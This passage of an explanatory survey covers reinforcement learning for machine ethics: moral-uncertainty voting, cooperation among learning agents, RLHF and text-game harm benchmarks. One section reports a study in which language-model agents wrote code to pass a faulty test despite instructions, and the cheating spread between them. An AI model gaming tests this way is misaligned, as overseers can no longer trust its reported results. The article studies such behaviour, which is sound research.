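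*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) relaxed the assumption that the person is rational and greatly reduced the computation required. The method could solve larger problems, in which the person still taught and the robot still interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

The assumption that the person knows θ is harder to accept in ethics. A person usually knows whether they prefer staples, but may not know whether it is right to lie to a frightened patient. The robot also aims to maximise this person's reward, so it would help them act cruelly if they were cruel.

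### Weighting moral theories by credence

If nobody knows which moral theory is right, the agent cannot find out by asking. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) study how an agent should act in this situation. They consider utilitarianism and deontology, and assume that the designer sets a fixed credence in each, perhaps from a survey.

*Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) gives two reasons for not relying on a single moral theory, both from earlier work by Bogosian. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and with so many rival theories, any one of them is unlikely to be right. The paper adds that learning from people does not solve the problem, because people disagree about the same dilemmas.

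The obvious method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Under each theory, every action has a choiceworthiness score. The agent chooses the action with the highest sum of scores, each weighted by the agent's credence in that theory.

Ethical theories may have no common unit. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 1,000 leaves its ranking of actions unchanged but gives it 1,000 times as much influence. Utilitarians can count the people harmed, but nothing in deontology determines how many injuries are as bad as one lie.

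*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how badly this can go. A firefighting robot has time to enter only one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are behind the closed door on the left. The robot has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism, which favours the left room because the expected number of people saved there is two. It has a credence of 0.01 in a form of deontology that imposes a near-absolute duty to save a person in visible danger.

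| Room | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Sum weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot enters the right-hand room because of a theory with only 1 per cent of the credence. Any credence above about 1 in 9,000 would have the same effect. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism. They propose either leaving out the most extreme scores before averaging or using the credence-weighted median score, and they prove that the median is never fanatical. But the median is hardly a fair compromise when there are only two theories, because it follows whichever has more than half the credence, and a theory with 49 per cent has no influence.

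### Letting the theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman solve this by making each theory's influence depend on its credence, not on the size of its scores. They call this proportional say and propose two voting systems based on it.

In Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory, and every learner receives the same budget of votes for each episode. At every step, each learner can spend votes for or against each action. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by its credence in that learner's theory, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. The learners train against one another, each learning to get the best outcome for its own theory.

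Variance voting doesn't let the learners choose their votes. It calculates each vote from the theory's Q-values:

vote for action a = credence × (Q(s, a) − average Q in state s) / σ

Here σ measures how widely the theory's Q-values typically spread around their average, across all the states the agent encounters. Dividing by σ puts the theories on a common scale.

The researchers compared the systems on versions of the trolley problem set in a small grid. In the classic version, a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent reaches a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Under utilitarianism, switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under deontology, only harm that the agent causes counts, so switching scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0.

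In a single trolley problem, Nash voting always sided with the theory that had more credence, no matter how many people were on the track. This is because each learner puts its whole voting budget on the action it prefers, however weak its preference. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with a single budget, the learners sometimes saved votes for a more serious case, so the stakes began to affect the result. Variance voting took the stakes into account even in a single problem.

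If the agent meets trolleys heading for two people and for ten people equally often, the formulas give the following results.

| Method | Credence in utilitarianism needed to switch, 2 people | Credence needed, 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | 50% | 10% |
| Nash voting | 50% | 50% |
| Variance voting | 87% | 42% |

If deontology's scores were all ten times larger, the figures in the first row would rise to 91 and 53 per cent, while the others would stay the same. However, variance voting measures the stakes only relative to those the agent usually faces. If every trolley were heading for ten people, the threshold would be 50 per cent, the same as if every trolley were heading for two.

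A second version of the problem tests whether the systems can compromise. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards two people, or push a large man in front of it. Here are the scores and the variance votes when ten people are on the track and the agent meets no other situation.

| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote before credence | Deontological vote before credence | Total at equal credence |
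|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | +0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Flip the switch | −2 | −1 | +0.58 | +0.39 | +0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | +0.98 | −0.21 |

The switch is neither theory's first choice, but it is acceptable under both. In the experiments, variance voting selected it whenever the credences were fairly close. Nash voting almost never did, because the learner with more credence could always force its preferred option. Nash voting sometimes produced a compromise when the learners had trained without knowing which theory they would face, because they could no longer vote as tactically.

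Variance voting has a different flaw, because adding an option that neither theory would choose can change the agent's decision. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the classic trolley problem. Utilitarianism scores this action at −300 and deontology scores it at −10. The agent then did nothing in many cases where it had previously flipped the switch. The doomsday action makes the utilitarian scores much more spread out, and variance voting divides by that spread, which shrinks the difference between one death and ten. When the only situation is ten people on the track, the credence in utilitarianism needed to flip the switch rises from 50 to 77 per cent.

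Nash voting was unaffected by the doomsday option. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a deterministic voting system can avoid every flaw of this kind only if it lets one voter decide everything or sometimes picks an option even though all the voters prefer the same alternative. Variance voting never picks such an option. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting sometimes does, and they decline to say which system is better.

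The doomsday problem looks serious for a real robot, which always has terrible options available. Its choice in an ordinary dilemma could depend on how many of these options its programmers happened to list as actions.

### Credences that change, and verdicts from a language model

Ecoffet and Lehman train their agent in simulation on many different credences in ethical theories, so it can use new ones without retraining. But its experience gives it no evidence about which theory is right, so a person has to supply the new credences.

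Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting credences to the situation, separately for each action. In a new version of the firefighting example, the left room contains insulin that could save many diabetics if a military blockade continues, and the right room contains an unconscious patient. The robot starts with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism. It has no time to predict reliably whether the blockade will continue, so Szabo and Modgil multiply that credence by 0.1 for the left room and rescale, which reduces it to 0.13. The credence stays at 0.6 for the right room, where the consequences are clear.

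They prove that such adjustments can make the agent choose one action when every theory scores another higher. Suppose one theory scores the left room 1 and the right-hand room 0, and another scores them 4 and 3, so both score the left room higher. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right-hand room, the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, and the robot goes right.

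Szabo and Modgil defend this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. That explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. The right-hand room scores higher overall only because most of its score comes from the theory that gives both rooms higher numbers. The robot is also unsure about the blockade, not about utilitarianism, which can already handle uncertain consequences by weighting them by their probability.

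Other researchers have used language models to make moral judgements. In *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025) use GPT-4o-mini to assess actions from the perspective of five approaches to ethics: consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and social justice. For each approach, the model assigns a degree of belief that each available action is best, not a credence in the approach itself. An algorithm combines these degrees of belief into a reward for fine-tuning an agent that has already learned its task. A penalty discourages the agent from departing too far from what it learned before.

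They tested the method on smaller or simplified versions of two of Wu and Lin's tasks, fetching milk past babies and rescuing elderly people from a motorway. It did better than feedback from simulated people on both tasks, but a hand-written reward did best on the milk task. On the motorway, the hand-written reward led to the most rescues but also too many collisions and lane changes, and the language model's feedback gave a better balance.

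Some results cast doubt on the verdicts themselves. The model sometimes identified a sleeping baby to the right and classed waking it as wrong, but still recommended going right, although going up would have been just as quick. When it answered as a consequentialist, it tended to stay in lane and rescued fewer people than with any of the other approaches, even though consequentialism judges actions by their results. When the researchers asked it simply to be moral, it woke more babies and comforted fewer.

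Dubey and colleagues' method of combining the beliefs is also questionable. It comes from engineering, where it merges readings from several sensors and gives less weight to any sensor that disagrees with the rest, since that sensor is probably broken. But a moral theory that disagrees with four others may be the only one that accounts for something important, and reducing its weight for that reason defeats the purpose of consulting it. All five sets of beliefs also come from one model, so they can agree because they share a mistake.

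People are often very uncertain about moral dilemmas, whereas language models tend to be overconfident, according to Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues in *Dropouts in Confidence*. Language models may therefore also be a poor source of credences, because an agent that relied on one would have little reason to ask anyone before acting.

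## Can moral behaviour arise among agents that learn together?

Most of the agents described so far learned in environments where no other agent was learning. When several agents learn at once, the best action for each depends on what the others are learning to do. Researchers study this with social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all act selfishly.

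### Why selfish agents learn to defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the agents' payoffs in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023). The first number in each cell is the agent's own payoff.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
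|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. If both players defect for this reason, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

Repeating the game can change this, because players can respond to each other's earlier moves. Suppose the other player cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move, and the discount factor is 0.9. Cooperating in every round is then worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting in every round is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22.

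Two learners are unlikely to discover this because they start by acting at random. While the other player's moves don't depend on the agent's, defecting earns one point more than cooperating in every round, so both learn to defect. In experiments by Tennant and colleagues, agents saw only the previous pair of moves and learned by Q-learning over 10,000 rounds. Two selfish agents ended up defecting against each other every time.

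### Moral rewards in place of payoffs

Tennant and colleagues then trained agents on a moral reward instead of the game's payoff. In the formulas below, R is the agent's own payoff and R′ is the other player's. The last two columns give the reward when the agent defects against a cooperator and when both cooperate.

| Agent | Moral reward | Payoffs 4, 1 | Payoffs 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | R + R′ | 5 | 6 |
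| Deontological | −5 for defecting if the other player cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 | −5 or 0 | 0 |
| Virtue: equality | 1 − (difference between R and R′) / (R + R′) | 0.4 | 1 |
| Virtue: kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Virtue: mixed | Average of equality and kindness, with kindness rescaled to a maximum of 1 | 0.2 | 1 |

For example, payoffs of 4 and 1 differ by 3 and add up to 5, so the equality reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

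The researchers paired every type of agent with every other and repeated each pairing 100 times.

| Pairing | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Selfish with selfish or equality | Both defect |
| Selfish with any other moral agent | The selfish agent always exploits the moral one |
| Any two of utilitarian, deontological, kindness and mixed | Both always cooperate |
| Equality with equality | Both defect in half the runs |
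| Equality with any other moral agent | Usually both cooperate, but the equality agent exploits the other in 15–20% of runs |

The utilitarian agent is easy to exploit. Cooperating raises the total payoff by 1 whatever the other player does, so the agent keeps cooperating with a player who always defects. The kindness agent does the same because its reward does not depend on what the other player does.

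The deontological agent's reward doesn't explain why it lets itself be exploited. Its norm only forbids defecting against someone who has just cooperated, so against a constant defector the agent gets a reward of 0 whether it cooperates or defects. Its Q-values for both actions start at 0 and stay there, so its choice presumably depends on how the program breaks ties. With a different rule for ties, an agent with the same norm could have defended itself by defecting.

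The equality agent has a different weakness. It earns the full equality reward even when both players defect, because their payoffs are equal. It exploited other moral agents because its training was unfinished, and in longer runs it slowly learned to cooperate with them.

The results also depend on the game. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone, and a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator. Selfish agents cooperated with most of the moral agents in more than 55 per cent of runs. They still exploited some opponents in up to 43 per cent of runs, although this earned them 4 points per round instead of 5. This may be a habit from early training, since both actions earn an average of 3 points against a player who acts at random.

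Tennant and colleagues describe their approach as bottom-up, but they wrote all the moral rewards by hand, and the agents learned only strategies for collecting them. The experiments are more informative about what happens when agents with different rewards meet. (Researchers have since used rewards of this kind to train a language model.)

### Choosing whom to play with

An agent that could leave an exploitative partner would be less vulnerable. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi let selfish Q-learners see how the others had recently played and choose a partner. The agents learned to cooperate without any moral reward.

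Suppose that two agents who cooperate get 3 points each, an agent who exploits a cooperator gets 4, and two agents who defect get 1 each. If cooperators always play with each other, they get 3 points per game. A defector averages more than that only if more than two-thirds of its partners cooperate, so it does worse than they do once enough cooperators avoid it. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) analyses this effect by deriving how a rule for choosing partners changes the rewards that agents learn from.

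This is the clearest case of cooperation arising without anyone rewarding it directly. But the agents cooperate because doing so increases their own reward, and they would presumably stop if others could no longer see their past moves or could no longer refuse to play with them.

Partner choice works less well when agents are rewarded for different things. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, created populations of 16 agents of nine types. The types were the selfish agent, four of the earlier moral agents and their four antisocial opposites, such as an aggressive agent rewarded for defecting. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent chose a partner and played one round with it.

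Cooperation was highest, at about 70 per cent, in the populations with a majority of utilitarian or kindness agents. This is not very surprising, because ten of the 16 agents in each had a reward that already favours cooperation (utilitarian, deontological or kindness). Selfish agents learned mostly to defect, though in the population with an equality majority they cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the equality agents.

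The population with a deontological majority also had ten such agents, but reached only 60 per cent cooperation. Its deontological agents cooperated almost all the time, but preferred to play with aggressive agents and with "anti-utilitarian" ones, whose reward is higher when the total payoff is lower. These partners exploited them, so deontological agents earned less from the game than any other type.

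Their choice makes sense given their reward. Agents in this experiment picked an action at random 5 per cent of the time, so even an agent that had learned to cooperate would defect in about 2.5 per cent of games. It would lose 5 each time it did this to a partner who had just cooperated, or 0.125 per game on average. There was no penalty for defecting against a partner who had just defected, so the safest way to avoid the loss was to stay away from cooperators.

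Tennant and colleagues present this as a danger of narrowly defined norms. The agents followed their norm almost perfectly, and this gave the worst-behaved members of the population partners to exploit. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil still lists large and diverse populations as a fundamental challenge for research on cooperation, and proposes that agents act on reputations assigned by third parties.

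### Learning to enforce a taboo

Agents can also punish bad behaviour, but the effect doesn't always last. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), agents that could punish each other but not choose partners cooperated more for a while, but then free-riding increased again. Populations with both punishment and partner choice ended up cooperating more.

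Punishing is a skill that agents have to learn. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies how they learn it in a simulated world where eight agents at a time look for berries. A berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats a poisonous berry, each further berry it eats is worth only 1 point. The delay makes it hard to tell which berry caused the drop, and agents trained without any rules never learned to avoid the poisonous colour.

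The researchers then made the poisonous berry taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target. The shooter lost 20 points for firing at an unmarked agent but earned 15 for hitting a marked one.

Agents first learned to punish marked agents, then to avoid the poisonous berry. Punishment solved the problem of delay because the penalty usually came soon after the agent ate the berry. Each punishment of a marked agent lowered the group's total by 20 points, but the group still finished with more points than groups without the rule.

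In a third condition, the researchers also made a harmless berry taboo. Agents lost points for eating it, but groups with both taboos still earned more in the middle of training than groups with only the useful one. The difference was statistically significant in two of ten stretches of training, after a correction for testing all ten.

Köster and colleagues explain this by the difference between enforcing rules and obeying them. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives everyone more practice at punishing. Once punishment is reliable, agents learn more quickly what to avoid. To test this, they placed trained agents one at a time in an empty room with a single object. Agents from groups with two taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry.

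The evidence for this explanation is good, but the agents did not invent either taboo. The researchers chose the forbidden berries, programmed the marking and set the reward for punishing, which was worth almost four berries. They acknowledge they have not shown that punishment would evolve without that reward. The agents also had no reason to distinguish the useful rule from the arbitrary one, because breaking either had the same social consequences. The same process could presumably teach them to enforce a harmful rule, such as a taboo on the only safe food.

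Norms that emerge from agents' own choices can also be unfair. Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri warn that when agents ignore how their decisions affect others, they can develop norms that subjugate some members of their society. The researchers built agents that also apply maximin, the principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. In simulated harvesting, societies of these agents developed fairer norms that left the worst-off member better off. But the researchers supplied the principle rather than having the agents learn it.

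### Could fairness emerge without a reward for fairness?

In *Passing the Moral Turing Test*, Haas proposes to avoid supplying the principle by using a "moral gridworld", a simple simulated environment in which an agent learns to trade off profit against fair dealing. It is based on the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they consider unfair, so an agent rewarded only with money may still learn to make fair offers.

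Suppose a proposer has 10 dollars to divide, and responders always accept an offer of 5, accept an offer of 3 in 60 per cent of cases and accept an offer of 1 in 10 per cent. The proposer earns 5 on average from offering 5, 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 from offering 3 and 9 × 0.1 = 0.9 from offering 1. It will learn to split the money equally, although nobody rewarded it for fairness.

Haas's proposal is theoretical, and the gridworld appears to be untested. In the closest experiment, from *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022), reinforcement learning agents played the Ultimatum Game with a computer model of a human responder and learned to adapt their behaviour rationally. This supports the idea that an agent can learn about fairness from how others react, without the expense of training it on real people.

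It is less clear that such an agent would value fairness. If the responders in the example were so poor that they always accepted 1 dollar, the proposer would learn to offer that and keep 9. It would have learned what other people will put up with, which depends on their bargaining power as well as their sense of justice. A convincing test would train an agent with responders who reject unfair offers and then pair it with some who cannot refuse.

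### Bad norms spread too

Agents that learn norms from one another can learn bad ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on cheating, with 20,111 language-model agents in total. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade any attempt to get round the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

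The best-known result comes from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated in 7 per cent of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed their teammates' code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of copying. Agents saw a cheat only if a teammate had produced one, which was more likely on problems where cheating was easy. The agents in teams also read that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, and this was enough to make many of them cheat. When Vaid controlled what was in the record, a single accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent, and from 9 to 86 per cent in another model, gpt-4.1.

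Unlike the agents in the berry world, these agents were released models whose weights stayed fixed, so no reward changed their policies. They responded to the text in their context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, so most of the effect had disappeared. The study therefore shows how quickly a bad norm can spread through a group, but not that training agents together would make cheating a lasting habit.

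Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated. Other agents can learn from even a rejected submission how to pass the faulty test. Cheating also spread without any labels when Vaid planted one persistent cheater in each network of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among the other agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

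Cheating did not spread to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models.

Honest agents could also slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early enough. When a teammate's cheat had no label and an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated. When the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the same warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

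## What happens when language models are trained this way?

Developers teach language models what people value mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference-based learning. The prompt serves as the state and the model's reply as the action. The training has three steps:

1. People see two replies to the same prompt and say which is better.
2. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score replies, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula.
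3. The language model trains by reinforcement learning to produce replies with high scores. A penalty discourages it from departing too far from its earlier behaviour, because it could otherwise lose other abilities, such as writing coherent text.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, give the best policy under this penalty:

new probability of a reply = old probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

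Here β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a patient asks about a test result, and the model is at first equally likely to reply bluntly or gently. If 73 per cent of raters prefer the gentle reply, the reward model scores it 1 point higher. The trained model then replies gently 73 per cent of the time if β = 1, but 99 per cent of the time if β = 0.2. So with a weak penalty, the model almost always gives the reply that only a majority of raters prefer.

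Nobody training a reward model writes down what makes a reply good. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, describe the model as learning values in a fully bottom-up way, and object that those values are never explicit enough for a person to check. The values also depend heavily on whom the developer recruits, as they do with demonstrations.

Knoks and Slavkovik point to two further problems that Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's moral behaviour may not carry over to new environments, and the agent can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. The second problem takes a different form in language models. They can produce a justification for almost anything, but it is hard to know whether that justification influenced the verdict.

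Constitutional AI makes some of the values explicit by having a model criticise and revise its own replies according to a list of written principles. Developers can also have a model, rather than people, compare replies, which is much cheaper. This approach combines top-down and bottom-up ethics, because people choose the principles but a model's earlier training determines how it applies a principle such as "be honest" in each case.

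### Points against harm in text games

Researchers have used text-based games to measure how far the pursuit of reward conflicts with ethics. Two influential benchmarks are Jiminy Cricket (Hendrycks et al., 2021) and MACHIAVELLI (Pan et al., 2023). In both, a classifier that had learned to recognise harmful actions steered the agent during training.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe the second benchmark and report newer results on it. MACHIAVELLI has 134 games with more than 572,000 scenarios, each offering a choice of actions. In one scenario, the player stands over a wounded man and can snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive. Labels record three kinds of harm:

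- **Violations** are acts that break a moral rule, such as killing, stealing or deceiving.
- **Power-seeking** covers gains in physical power, money, social influence and influence over others' well-being.
- **Disutility** counts the scenarios in which the agent makes other characters worse off.

Pan and colleagues gave their agent an "artificial conscience". A language model scored each action for harm, and if the score exceeded a threshold, the program subtracted a penalty from the action's Q-value. Mujtaba and colleagues instead left training unchanged and, during play, mixed the agent's action probabilities with those from a classifier that favoured actions without a particular kind of harm. If the agent gives snapping the man's neck a probability of 0.9 and the classifier gives it 0.1, an equal mixture gives it 0.5.

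The agents were tested on ten games. The table shows the points each agent earned as a percentage of those available, and the harm it caused as a percentage of the harm caused by an agent that acts at random.

| Agent | Points | Power-seeking | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 164 | 162 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
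| Steered during play, equal mixture | 15.6 | 96 | 100 |
| Steered during play, classifier only | 11.9 | 88 | 95 |
| Language model told to behave ethically | 12.4 | 99 | 97 |

Training on points alone made agents much more harmful than agents acting at random. The artificial conscience removed most of the extra harm and lost only 2 of the 30 points. The averages don't support Mujtaba and colleagues' view that their own method is superior. The equal mixture reduced violations by only 6 more than the conscience did, and it lost almost half the points. With the classifier in full control, the agent scored no better than one acting at random.

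Steering during play works better than the conscience against one specific harm. An agent steered only against killing scored 50 for killing, compared with 102 for the agent with the conscience. Steering also needs no retraining, so a designer can change the target at any time. But reducing one harm can increase another, because deception is often the alternative to violence in the games. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents with a conscience towards harm instead, the agents killed and deceived at rates close to those of agents trained on points alone.

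The language model in the table is LLaMA 2, from 2023, so its low score is weak evidence of how current models would play. Even the best agents in the table committed about as many violations as random play, which is a low standard for ethical behaviour.

### Moral rewards without human feedback

Tennant and colleagues tried to avoid RLHF's hidden values by giving a language model the explicit moral rewards they had earlier used for simpler agents. They trained Gemma 2, a small model with about 2 billion parameters, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each prompt contained the payoffs and both players' previous moves. The researchers labelled the options "action1" and "action2" and never named the game, so that the model could not simply repeat text about the Prisoner's Dilemma from its training data.

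The opponent played tit-for-tat, which means copying the model's previous move. The researchers trained the model on each reward five times, for 1,000 rounds of updates.

| Reward | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | To defect |
| Deontological: a penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated | Almost never to break the norm, and to cooperate in general |
| Utilitarian: the sum of both payoffs | To cooperate |
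| Its own payoff with the deontological penalty | To cooperate about half the time, while avoiding defection against cooperators |

The selfish model did badly even at maximizing its own payoff, because constant cooperation earns more than constant defection against tit-for-tat. It probably didn't learn to cooperate because training credited each move only with its immediate payoff.

Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for the first half of training and a moral reward for the second half. These models partly stopped defecting during training, and in later tests they behaved much like models trained only on the moral reward. This suggests that a developer could correct a selfish model without training a new one from scratch.

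The researchers then tested the models on four other two-player games, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4". The deontological model still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, including one where both players had to defect to get the highest total payoff, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise the total.

Changing the labels was also a weak test, because "action3" meant cooperation and had the lower number, just as "action1" did in training. A model that had simply learned to pick the lower number would have looked cooperative. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original labels, the model could not adapt and its behaviour changed. The trained models even chose between the labels in a similar pattern when the prompt contained no payoffs.

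*MoralReason* (2025) argues that the experiment's training and test games are too similar for success to prove that the model learned a general principle. That criticism seems right, especially for the utilitarian model. The deontological result is stronger evidence, because that model responded to the other player's previous move, which a fixed preference for one label would not explain.

### Rewards from a survey of values

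Moral rewards based on payoffs require a payoff table, which most conversations do not have. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) base their rewards on the World Values Survey, which records the views of people in many countries on topics such as religion, work and family. They selected 62 questions that GPT-4o judged relevant to core values and whose most common answer differs between countries, then turned each country's most common answer to each question into a statement. One of Turkey's statements is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time.

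The training covered nine countries, with 500 questions for each. For every question, a program picks the most closely related of eight groups of statements, such as the group on gender roles. GPT-4o-mini then compares the model's reply with the country's statements in that group. A reply scores 1 if it supports at least one statement and contradicts none, −1 if it contradicts any, and 0 if it is unrelated or evasive. The researchers labelled 101 replies by hand, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs 81 per cent of the time.

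They compared this method with fine-tuning the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on example answers. The table gives averages across the nine countries when a single model was trained on all of them.

| Test | Before training | Trained on example answers | CultureRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with survey answers (higher is better) | 72.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Distance from national scores on a second values questionnaire (lower is better) | 246 | 135 | 118 |
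| Detection of offensive or biased text in local languages (higher is better) | 41.2 | 42.1 | 48.2 |

The first test is the least informative, because the rewards come from the same survey as the test. The third is the most independent, but about half of CultureRL's lead on it comes from China, where the score was 62 compared with 34. In a further comparison of longer answers, GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's for most countries. However, GPT-4o was given the survey statements, so the comparison measured agreement with the same norms that the training had rewarded.

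A more serious problem is that the method treats a country's most common answer as correct. In one test, a person asked whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained for Iraq answered yes, because family is very important in Iraqi culture. The model trained on examples acknowledged that the person might feel conflicted and offered points to consider. Zhao and colleagues present the firm answer as better, but it ignores why someone might have broken with their family, and an Iraqi who disagreed with the majority would still get the majority's view. Training encourages this because an answer that avoids taking a side receives no reward.

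### Does arguing well lead to judging well?

A developer could reward good moral arguments rather than particular conclusions, and hope that better judgement follows. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with a version of Gemma 4 with about 4 billion parameters.

One study used dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels. A language model expressed each as two duties in formal logic, and a program checked that a person could fulfil either duty but not both. This left 156 dilemmas without an easy compromise. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and the arguments it picked earned more reward.

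The model was a reasonable judge of arguments that people had written. When it preferred the same argument regardless of which of the two came first, it agreed with human raters 78.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether the training improved its moral judgement on other material.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
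| Gives indirect advice on everyday problems | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgement did not improve. When two people in a quarrel each gave their own account, the model still sided with both almost as often as before.

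The training mainly changed how the model wrote. It used "must" and "should" much more often, wrote shorter sentences and made fewer concessions to the other side. The reward favoured words like "must" over every other feature the researchers measured. The same style appeared under all five moral theories. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to use the easiest premise, which is the one in the user's question.

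The reward also didn't depend on whether the verdict was right, because the logic program checked that two duties conflicted but not which mattered more. An eloquent defence of the wrong duty could score as high as a defence of the right one. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out training moral reasoning with a better reward. The researchers tested one small model and trained each version only once, although two variants of the training gave the same overall pattern.

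Adding four worked examples to the original model's prompt, without any training, made it even more consistent. With the examples, it changed its verdict in only 2.1 per cent of cases and sided with both parties in 26.8 per cent, but it accepted the user's framing in 29 per cent. A developer who checked only for consistency would have chosen this version and missed the problem.

### Recovering a reward that people can read

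Inverse reinforcement learning is another way to find out what a model learns from a reward. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using it to examine the reward models in RLHF, which are hard to interpret. Researchers have since used it to build a readable reward and to reconstruct a hidden one.

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) infers a reward from example replies using only eight features, which cover helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. As in MORAL, the reward comes from a classifier that learns to distinguish the expert's replies from the model's, and the researchers refit the classifier as the model changes. A person can read the classifier's weights to see, for example, whether it rewards length.

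They used 4,000 example replies, half written for adults and half for children. The percentages below show how often another model chose the trained model's reply over the original model's, leaving out ties.

| Training | Replies preferred |
|---|---|
| Copying the examples | 79.0% |
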